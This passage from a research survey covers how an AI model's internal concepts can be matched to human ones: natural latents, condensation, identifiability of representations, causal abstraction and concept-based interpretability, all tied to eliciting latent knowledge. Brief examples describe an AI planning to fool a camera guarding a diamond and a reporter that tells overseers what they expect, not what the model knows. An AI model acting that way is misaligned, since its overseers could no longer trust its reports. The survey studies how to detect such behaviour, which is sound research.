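The median is redundant but not natural, because it does not distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 90% of the time, so the two batches remain correlated given the median. The bias rounded to some precision is a better candidate, but coarse rounding still leaves some correlation, and as the rounding gets finer, the two batches more often yield different rounded values.

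### What the theorem assumes

An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂ and the two parts are otherwise unrelated. This condition is strict, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate. The size of the errors then matters very much and depends partly on how one groups the observations. Their bounds get worse as the number of observed parts grows, so they advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observations of 500 rolls each.

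Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. The first case above has four recorded bits, two of which are copies of S. If Bob puts both copies of S in one part and both private bits in the other, his two parts are independent, so a latent that never varies is enough to explain them. Bob's latent is therefore not guaranteed to contain S, even though he saw the same data as Alice and made the same predictions.

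The "only if" half depends on Bob being free to use any latent that mediates, including a raw copy of X₁. Real minds have limited memory and have learned under particular pressures, so they might all share a concept that isn't natural. Without a natural latent, a translation isn't guaranteed, but one may still exist.

Finally, a function from B to A may exist without anyone being able to find it or compute it in reasonable time, for example if Bob stores S in encrypted form. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. A guarantee that a translation exists therefore leaves much of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge unsolved, since ARC worries that the honest translation may take too many resources to learn.

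### When one agent predicts better

A superhuman AI would not make the same predictions as a person, so the theorem as stated does not apply to the case that alignment researchers care about most. Its first half can still hold when Alice and Bob disagree somewhat, because the proof uses only Bob's probabilities. Under those probabilities, Bob's latent must mediate, and Alice's two ways of reading her latent, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), must agree.

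If Alice's latent is exactly redundant and Bob rules out every event that Alice rules out, then the two readings of her latent always agree in Bob's model too. His latent therefore determines hers, even if her other probabilities are badly wrong. But if Alice is certain that two copies of a bit always match while Bob knows that they differ one time in ten, her single concept corresponds to two variables in his model, and a translation is no longer guaranteed.

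Approximate redundancy is more fragile. Suppose the owner of ARC's SmartVault can tell whether the diamond is there from either a camera or a scale under the pedestal. The two ordinarily almost never disagree, so for the owner the diamond's presence is close to a natural latent. But the AI may be considering a plan that fools the camera but not the scale. Given that plan, the AI expects the two to disagree, so the diamond's presence is no longer redundant over these two observations. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the AI's latent contains the owner's concept, although it may.

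Wentworth and Lorell's application to science has the same limit. They argue that a concept from an old theory will carry over into any later theory if the concept is a natural latent over parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. So people can expect their concepts to carry over into a better model where their own predictions were already good, but eliciting latent knowledge matters most where their predictions are bad.

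### The natural abstraction hypothesis and its critics

The theorem is part of a broader programme on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has developed over several years. According to this hypothesis, the details of the world can be summarised compactly at a high level, and many different kinds of mind will learn the same summaries. A mouse fleeing a cat has to track where the cat is heading but not how each hair moves, because the effects of the hairs are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. The same would be true of almost any creature or machine that needed to track the cat.

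The theorem does not establish the hypothesis, because it does not show that the world is full of natural latents or that minds represent them in a usable form. Wentworth and Lorell offer empirical hints to support these claims. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. Neural networks contain many recognizable human concepts, and separately trained networks seem to converge on similar representations. Wentworth and Lorell also give an informal argument. A system with limited capacity to pass information from one observation to the prediction of another should tend to pass on the smallest mediator. A system that must cope with missing inputs should tend to track whatever it can recover from several of its inputs.

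Critics were often unimpressed by the programme's earlier mathematics. One important theorem held only for an infinite collection of variables, and one critic objected that we could therefore learn nothing from it about windows, because there are only finitely many of them. A second result described what follows if a small summary captures everything relevant in the observations. The critic replied that the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining, and Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

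A longer review added that the theorems did not cover how a mind encodes its abstractions and depended on the choice of variables, and that the programme had produced few experiments after several years. Wentworth largely accepted the points about encoding and infinite limits and said work on both was under way. Wentworth also replied that experiments at this stage were meant to find the right answers quickly rather than to produce a defensible proof.

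The 2025 theorem deals with the complaint about infinity, because it works for two observations and states its errors. The dispute about variables is still open. Wentworth argues that, because causes act locally in physics, it makes sense to split the world into regions of space and time and ignore odd mixtures of distant regions. The reviewers doubted this because physicists often describe a group of particles using its centre of mass, which depends on every particle, and each particle's distance from that centre. Locality seems a good reason to expect rough agreement about cats and windows, but it less clearly settles how to divide up abstract subjects, such as a person's intentions or the honesty of an answer, which have no obvious location.

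One critic also guessed that a definition loose enough to admit windows will admit a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals will decide which ones it uses. The theorem partly answers this objection, because if Bob's latent explains everything that connects two parts of the world, it determines any natural latent over them, whether or not Bob has any use for it. But Bob's latent can determine a concept without representing it in a form that Bob could use or an outsider could read. A more philosophical objection is that even temperature requires the observer to choose which details of the molecules to ignore.

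### A proof that took a year

Before 2025, Wentworth and Lorell mostly worked with a looser definition, the stochastic natural latent. It still has to mediate, but the parts do not have to reveal its value. Each part only has to contain all the information about the latent that both parts contain together. The errors are the mutual informations I(L; X₁ | X₂) and I(L; X₂ | X₁), which measure how much one part adds about L when the other is already known. The stricter, deterministic kind gives the cleaner guarantee described above. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one exists too.

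*Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural latent* presented a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a step that failed. A year later, *Redux* (Lorell, 2026) presented a new proof, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with the help of language models. It shows that for any two finite observations there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Other contributors soon lowered the constant to 698 and then 96, and extended the result to any number of observations.

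The size of the constant factor matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 guarantees only that the deterministic latent's error is at most 1.77 bits, and that bound is useless if the concept itself contains one bit. A factor of 96 guarantees an error below 0.1 bits. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, and it cannot be below 1.948.

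One reader would have preferred a version that allowed no increase in the mediation error and limited only the redundancy error. Another reader posted a counterexample to that version from Claude Opus 5. It uses a bit X₁, a noisy copy that agrees with it 90% of the time, and a latent that reveals X₁ in a random 1% of cases and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.526 bits, just under the 0.531 bits of a constant latent, and a redundancy error of less than 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much. As the 1% is reduced toward zero, the ratio grows without limit. The counterexample doesn't contradict the proved result, which adds the two kinds of error together. By that measure, the constant latent is almost as good as the one that occasionally reveals X₁.

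### Condensation

A natural latent is a single concept that connects a fixed set of observations. Most knowledge has more structure, with some concepts that bear on everything and others on only a few things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers this more general case. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to keep the total amount of text in the notebooks small. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it helps to put that material in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects. Otherwise a visitor who asked about both would need two copies of it.

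Condensation minimizes the amount one has to read to answer each set of questions, whereas ordinary data compression minimizes the length of the whole record and may make it unreadable. In the probabilistic version, each notebook is a latent, and its length is its entropy given the latents with broader tags. The amount one has to read for a set of questions can never be less than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every set.

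*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, again with equal chances. One could store each word separately, store the topic once for all three words, or mistakenly tag the topic as relevant only to words 2 and 3 and so have to store word 1 in full. These options require the following numbers of bits.

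| Question about | Separate words | Topic tagged for all three | Topic tagged for 2 and 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| all three words | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Only the correct tagging reaches the minimum in every row. The topic is also an exact natural latent over the three words, because it can be determined from any one of them and the words are independent given the topic.

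Eisenstat proved that, given two perfect condensations of the same data, any latent in one is a function of the latent with the same tags in the other, together with the other's latents whose tags include all of those and more. For example, Alice might record "cat" and "hammer" as 0 and "dog" and "saw" as 1, while Bob records "cat" and "saw" as 0 and "dog" and "hammer" as 1. Neither can work out the other's digit from their own digit alone, but they can once they know whether the topic is animals or tools, and they agree exactly about the topic.

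In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) prove that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this theorem, in which one latent has all the tags and nothing lies above it. They also illustrate what the general theory adds, using 36 points on a plane in four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two groups. The shape is relevant to every point, the centre of a group to half of them, and the centre of a cluster to a quarter. A model with this structure comes close to the minimum for most sets of points. A model that predicts each point from all the previous ones describes the whole data set just as well but does badly on most smaller sets. The first model is still imperfect, because one point gives only a rough idea of where its cluster's centre is.

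Condensation shares some weaknesses with natural latents. Demski points out that even an approximate condensation is not always possible. The theory counts only the effort of fetching information and ignores the effort of computing with it, and its rule that every tagged notebook must be fetched is artificial. Eisenstat's agreement theorem also requires that people have settled on the same questions, much as Wentworth and Lorell's requires that they agree on how to divide the observations.

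In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) tries to widen the range of cases in which the theorem is useful. The current conditions work best when concepts differ clearly in scale. They work poorly for a tree and one of its large branches. An observer who has not looked at the branch has only a poor idea of the tree's overall shape, but a clean match between two models requires recovering that shape without using the branch.

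Two models of a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at each moment, may agree only in a weaker sense. Each model might record the point's position at a few moments and then fill in the intervals more and more finely. If the models start from different moments, their variables will not match one to one, but a few variables in one model should still determine each variable in the other to a good approximation. If human and AI concepts are related in this way, a translator would have to use several of the AI's variables for each human concept, and a search for a single matching variable would fail.

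Kirchner also computed condensation scores for features taken from small language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, got 86% of the way to the score of the true concepts. It also did best on the openings of children's stories. But when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first, an older statistical method scored higher, because the autoencoder used up its features on single words. These results show that the score depends on how well a method's assumptions fit the data, but they don't test whether two good condensations of a real model's activations agree on its concepts. Kirchner suggests testing this directly by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they find.

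## How many different translations fit the same system?

Even when a good translation exists, others may fit the same evidence just as well. Quine made the best-known case for this in *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "moment in the life of a rabbit" fit equally well, since nobody can see one of the three without the other two. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but would first have to translate "the same as". A rival who favours rabbit parts can translate that phrase as "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that no further fact makes one of these translations correct and the others wrong.

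### Making the teacher's answers true

A related argument from logic applies to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). An interpretation of a language assigns an object to every name and a set of objects to every predicate. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes all of them true. Logicians routinely build such interpretations from natural numbers alone.

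Training a reporter on a teacher's answers is in effect a search for an interpretation of the predictor's internal state that makes those answers true. A large predictor has so many variables that many interpretations will do this, including some that match the word "diamond" to variables unrelated to diamonds. A reporter could even work out what the teacher would say about a new case and then construct an interpretation that makes that answer true. It would formally be translating, but it would give the same answers as a human simulator.

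Some of the rival interpretations are harmless. Suppose the world contains only a diamond and an egg. Let "the diamond" refer to the egg and "the egg" to the diamond. Then let "is in the vault" apply to the egg exactly when the diamond is in the vault, and to the diamond exactly when the egg is. Every sentence keeps its truth value in every situation, so a reporter using this interpretation would answer every question correctly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used such permutations to argue that the truth of our sentences cannot determine what our words refer to.

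The owner of the vault doesn't need to settle that. The danger comes from dictionaries that match the teacher's answers but are wrong in other cases, such as one that translates "the diamond is in the vault" as "the camera shows a diamond".

One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts, who examine how the predictor computes as well as whether an answer is true. The experts could also follow each of the predictor's concepts from when it first appears in training. The reporter would still copy any mistake the experts make consistently.

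### What a network's predictions leave open

For neural networks, it is possible to calculate how much freedom remains. A language model's last layer turns the text so far, x, into an activation f(x). The model also stores a vector g(y) for each token y, a word or piece of a word that could come next. The score of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

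p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every f(x) with Af(x) and every g(y) with the inverse transpose of A applied to g(y). The two changes cancel in the dot product, so every score and prediction stays the same.

For example, let f(x) = (1, 2) and g(y) = (3, 1), which gives a score of 3 + 2 = 5. Let A double the first coordinate and halve the second. The activation becomes (2, 1), the token's vector becomes (1.5, 2), and the score is still 3 + 2 = 5. But the angles between activations can change, and researchers often use the cosine of that angle to measure how similarly a model represents two inputs. Two inputs with activations (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.80. After the change, their activations are (2, 1) and (4, 0.5), and the cosine is about 0.94. The model's predictions are the same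 in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the two cosines.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) sets out a result called linear identifiability, which earlier researchers had proved. Under one condition, if two models of this form have activations of the same dimension M and give the same probability to every output for every input, their activations can differ only by a single invertible matrix A, so that f(x) = Af′(x) for every input x.

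The proof is short. Choose a reference token y₀. In the first model,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)),

and the same holds for the second model with f′ and g′. The left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides are too. Now choose M other tokens and make their difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input. If L is invertible, multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) as a fixed matrix times f′(x).

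The theorem's condition, called diversity, makes L invertible. It requires the difference vectors of the tokens to span all M dimensions, and the differences between activations to do the same. A yes-or-no classifier with two-dimensional activations fails the condition because it has only one difference vector. If that vector is (1, 0), the second coordinate of the activation never affects an answer and could be anything. Language models usually meet the condition easily. GPT-2, for example, has around 50,000 tokens but only on the order of a thousand activation dimensions.

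### When two models only nearly agree

Two separately trained models never agree exactly, so it matters whether the theorem still holds when they differ slightly. It does not when the difference is measured by KL divergence, the usual measure. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though no linear map comes close to matching their activations. Ordinary training in effect minimizes this same divergence between the model and its data.

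Their construction places the label vectors around a circle, in a different order for each model. Each input's activation lies close to the vector for its correct label. Both models therefore give the correct label the highest probability, but they differ on which label comes second. Lengthening all the label vectors pushes the second label's probability towards zero in both models. KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so this difference then adds almost nothing to the total. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of activations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

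Something similar happened in networks with two-dimensional activations that were trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, they show that equally good models can have different representations, but not that nearly identical models can. Two dimensions also force classes to be neighbours in a way that hundreds would not. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

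A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), the same group compares the scores themselves, also called logits, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The squared logit distance d² is the average over inputs of the summed squared differences between the two models' scores, after shifting each model's scores to average zero. A disagreement about an improbable token now counts in full. The bound is

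mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ),

where m is the dimension of the activations and μ is the variance of one model's scores in the direction where they vary least, leaving out directions in which they cannot vary at all. With 50 dimensions and μ = 0.1, a squared distance of 0.5 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9.

KL divergence bounds the logit distance d only if both models give every token a probability of at least some floor τ. Then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot be higher than 1 in 50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Guaranteeing that d² is at most 1 would require a divergence below about 0.00000004. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound has no practical use.

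These results concern only the last layer, where the model combines activations with the token vectors linearly. Interpretability researchers mostly study earlier layers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to those earlier layers. Suppose two trained models compute the same final output, and the layers after the one being studied stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then a rigid map (an orthogonal map plus a shift) matches the two models' activations at that layer to within an error proportional to √(2L + L²). If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. If they change distances by up to 10%, the square root is 0.46, and if they change them by up to a factor of two, it is 1.73.

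Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is difficult to test. It is also demanding, because a layer that discards information brings quite different activations close together. The researchers measured the mismatch directly in pairs of models that differed only in their training run. The models in each pair were clearly related but far from interchangeable. For two language models of 160 million parameters, the best rigid map left an average error of 15% of the width of the whole cloud of activations, and the best linear map left 13%. For two image classifiers, the errors were 21% and 17.5%.

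### From whole spaces to single concepts

A natural latent, where one exists, picks out an individual concept, while linear identifiability only matches one whole space of activations with another. If one network stores a cup's distance from the door as its first coordinate, then by the theorem some weighted sum of the other network's activations gives the same number, but the theorem gives no reason to single out that sum from the infinitely many others.

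More can be proved if someone already has the concept. Nielsen and colleagues prove that when a linear probe can read a concept from one model's last layer, a linear probe on a second model can read it too, with an error of at most a constant times the squared logit distance between the models. To test this in practice, they trained student networks to imitate a teacher on bird pictures. Each picture had one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour, which a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to minimize KL divergence classified the birds as well as the teacher, but probes on their activations identified the attribute little better than chance. When students were trained to minimize a form of logit distance instead, the probes came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

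Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to reach the concepts without being given them. They assume that text arises from hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, and that a passage together with its next token nearly determines what those values are. With some further conditions on the tokens, a model that predicts perfectly has last-layer activations of the form

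f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The activation then contains the model's degree of belief in each combination, but mixed together by a matrix that nobody knows. Twenty yes-or-no concepts already have more than a million combinations, far more than the activation has dimensions, so in general nobody could undo the mixing even if they knew A.

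The formula helps explain why simple methods work as often as they do. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions, or more generally as linear subspaces, in their activation space. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence for it. First, the difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen". Second, adding a fixed vector to an activation can change one aspect of the output, for example from false to true. Third, linear probes can read many concepts. All three would follow if activations were weighted sums of log-probabilities of concepts.

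A more basic reason to expect linearity at the last layer is that the log-odds of any two next tokens are a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so whatever affects those odds has to be present in a linear form. Earlier layers don't have this constraint, and some research suggests that language models use trigonometry to add numbers.

To find individual directions without labels, Nelson and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes along which the values are as statistically independent as possible. Independence singles out particular axes unless the data follow a bell curve in every direction, in which case a rotated set works equally well. Where ICA works, only the order and signs of the axes remain undetermined. The best rigid map between two models did better than only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Without using any inputs to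 match the models, ICA achieved 25% of that improvement on the pair of language models and 59% on a pair of image models.

Even if two training runs always arrived at the same axes, those axes might not be the real factors behind the data. Nelson and colleagues call arriving at the same axes statistical identifiability, and recovering the real factors structural identifiability. To prove structural identifiability, they have to assume that the real factors are independent of each other and that the data depend on them in a way that roughly preserves distances. On four sets of images with known factors, ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65 on a measure of how well each learned variable keeps to a single factor. But human concepts are seldom independent; cups, for example, are more common in kitchens than in car parks.

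### Causal abstraction and the non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers can also test a translation by intervening on the network. In causal abstraction, a researcher writes a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and matches each of the algorithm's intermediate variables to some part of the network's activations. The algorithm counts as a description of the network if changing any of these parts always has the effect that changing the matching variable would have.

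The standard test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network receives four letters and has to answer yes if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. For A, A, B, C the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. A candidate algorithm starts by computing whether the first pair matches. The researcher runs the network on a second input, D, E, F, F, whose first pair doesn't match, and copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds this fact into the run on A, A, B, C. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the network should switch its answer to yes. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

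The fact may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an invertible map φ to convert the activation into new coordinates, swap some of those, and convert the result back. The usual method learns an orthogonal φ from examples. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as a description of any network, given five assumptions:

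- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since no two inputs share an activation, the activation identifies the input, and φ can compute from it whatever the algorithm would compute. Since every output has an activation that produces it, φ can make every swap end on an activation that gives the required answer, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

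The experiments went further than the theorem, because they found accurate translations even for networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, and the model has to continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models with random weights and 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible enough φ, interchange accuracy reached 100% at every size.

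A map that exists in theory may still be hard to learn. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, which suggests that φ had partly memorized the names. On the letter-matching problem (with lists of numbers in place of letters), flexible maps reached over 80% on random networks for one algorithm but stayed near 50% for another, even on a trained network. Testing on new kinds of input therefore rules out some spurious translations, but the theorem does not guarantee that it rules out all of them.

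The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle anticipated this difficulty when they argued that, on a loose enough account of what it is to carry out a computation, almost any physical object carries out any computation. Many replied that requiring the right causes and effects would solve the problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this debate to neural networks and concludes that causal requirements are not enough if the choice of map is unrestricted.

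Researchers have to choose which maps to allow between a network and an algorithm, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They will find any algorithm in any network if they allow every map, but they may miss whatever the network encodes non-linearly if they allow only linear ones.

### What could narrow the choice?

Restricting the maps to linear ones is well justified at the last layer, but at earlier layers the support for it comes from experience. It is also hard to interpret why a linear map fails, as the probes of Othello-GPT showed.

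A broader reason to prefer simple maps is that if a map is too simple to compute the concept by itself, the network must have done most of the computing. In the 410-million-parameter language model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy throughout training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. The complexity of the map needed can therefore indicate something about what the network has learned, even when the best achievable score does not. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and researchers who train probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it. Linear maps sometimes even scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they may have been doing some of the computing too. A preference for simple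 maps can also exclude the right one if honest translation becomes more complicated as models grow, as ARC fears.

A preference for sparsity, which means describing each activation with as few active directions as possible, can determine the axes when rotated ones would otherwise fit equally well. Suppose a network produces the activations (3, 0) and (0, 2), each of which uses one coordinate. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns them into roughly (2.1, 2.1) and (−1.4, 1.4), which use two coordinates each, so the preference selects the original axes. This approach assumes that only a few of the many possible concepts apply to any one input. It can mislead when concepts occur together. If every cup in the data came with a saucer, one direction for the pair would be sparser than two separate ones. Different sparse autoencoders, which rely on this principle, can also find different concepts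 in the same network.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that even linear maps and rotations can pass interchange tests for the wrong reason. These tests require a concept to play the right causal role, which seems like the strongest requirement because it concerns what the network uses and not only what it contains. Imagine a language model in which one number, s, controls the verb. The model writes "is" if s is negative and "are" if s is positive. Another number, d, represents the subject's gender and has no effect on the verb. Suppose s = −1 and d = −2 for "the man next to the counter", and s = −1 and d = 2 for "the woman next to the counter".

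We can also describe these activations by p = s + d and q = s − d, which amounts to a 45-degree rotation with some rescaling. The man's sentence has p = −3 and q = 1, and the woman's has p = 1 and q = −3. Copying the woman's p into the man's sentence gives p = 1 and q = 1. Since s is half the sum of p and q, it is now 1, and the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender this way.

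In a real model with a billion parameters, Sutter and colleagues found a map that produced this false link between gender and verb number. They found a more troubling case in Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Researchers had thought it plausible that the model computes whether to carry a one. Sutter and colleagues could not locate such a variable with rotations, but they could with a slightly more flexible linear map, and swapping the variable's value changed the tens digit as expected. However, when they deleted the two dimensions they had found with this map, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model apparently does not need those dimensions for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

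Some ambiguity is harmless even by causal standards. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates. They prove that the changes of coordinates which preserve every causal description built on the blocks are exactly those that rearrange information invertibly within each block and then reorder the coordinates. In the room with the cup, one block might hold the cup's two coordinates and another the lamp's brightness. Rotating the cup's coordinates is harmless because setting the whole block still puts the cup in a definite place. Mixing blocks generally causes problems. Their smallest example has two bits, and the new first bit records whether the old ones differ. The instruction "set the first bit to 0" then becomes "copy the second bit into the first", which doesn't set either bit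 to a fixed value.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how much ambiguity the usual criteria leave in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true but not both. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second. These two algorithms give the same answers but use different intermediate values.

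Two different algorithms each achieved perfect interchange accuracy at several places in the network. Starting from parts of the network also failed to identify a single explanation. Many different parts computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single part allowed several consistent interpretations of its neurons. These results used only groups of neurons, without an elaborate map φ.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary. If researchers only want to predict and control a network, any explanation that lets them do so is good enough, and they can use several at once. This is reasonable if the explanations agree wherever anyone relies on them, including on inputs that nobody has been able to test.

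## How are a model's internal states matched to human concepts?

Interpretability researchers have no theory that identifies the right mapping between a network's internal states and human concepts, so they choose one and test it. Some start with a human concept, such as stripes, and look for it in the network, but they can miss any concept they didn't think of. Others use an algorithm to split the network's activations into parts, then look for a human name for each part. The names can be convincing even when the parts have little effect on what the network computes.

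### Looking for stripes

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat interpretation as a function from a network's activations to a space of human concepts, and define each concept by examples. To find the concept of stripes in an image classifier, a researcher collects pictures of striped things (a few dozen can be enough) and a set of random pictures. The researcher runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

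Up to this point the method is an ordinary probe. The next step tests whether the direction matters to the network's answer. Let h(a) be the score for "zebra" when the layer's activation is a. The sensitivity of the answer to stripes for a given picture is

S = ∇h(a) · v,

the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves towards stripes. If the gradient ∇h(a) is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a small push towards stripes makes "zebra" more likely. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

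Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In widely used classifiers, the concept of stripes passed this test for the zebra class, and red passed for fire engines. The test rejects vectors that reflect only chance, but it doesn't catch a consistent confusion like the one between the lamp and the cup's position. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, so the vector had apparently picked up what chief executives wear.

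Human concepts can match a network's internal representations surprisingly well. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. The match may weaken in deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre could be read with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% from the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The paper concludes that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. As with the Othello-GPT probes, though, a low score may only mean that the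 concepts take another form.

### Building the concepts in

Developers can avoid the search by making the network use human concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts c from the input x, then predicts the answer y from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. If g is the part that predicts the concepts and f the part that predicts the answer, the version that trains both parts together minimizes

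Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ],

where L_Y penalizes wrong answers, L_C penalizes wrong concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. A user who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge on an X-ray for a bone spur can correct that one value, and the answer changes accordingly.

Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On the birds, the jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified the species in 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for a standard network. Its error on the attributes was 3.1%, while linear probes on the standard network had an error of 9.3%. Concepts were therefore much easier to read from a network trained to use them than from a standard network probed after training.

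But a unit trained to match "black wings" may not respond to wings. In the bird data, every bird of a species had the same attribute labels, so a network could recognize a crow by its beak and output "black wings" without detecting the wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that when both parts train together, the concept values can also encode facts about the answer beyond whether each concept is present. For instance, 0.93 for "black wings" could come to mean a crow and 0.97 a raven. This may partly explain why the jointly trained bird model beat the version whose second part learned only from the true attributes, which got 24.0% of species wrong.

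Newer versions don't use human labels. A language model generates the concepts, and a second network labels each picture with the ones that apply by comparing images with text. The labels are only as reliable as that network. A more basic limitation for alignment is that the method needs a list of concepts in advance. Radiologists already grade knees by the ten concepts in the X-ray study, but nobody has such a list for everything a general-purpose model does.

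### Starting from the network's own directions

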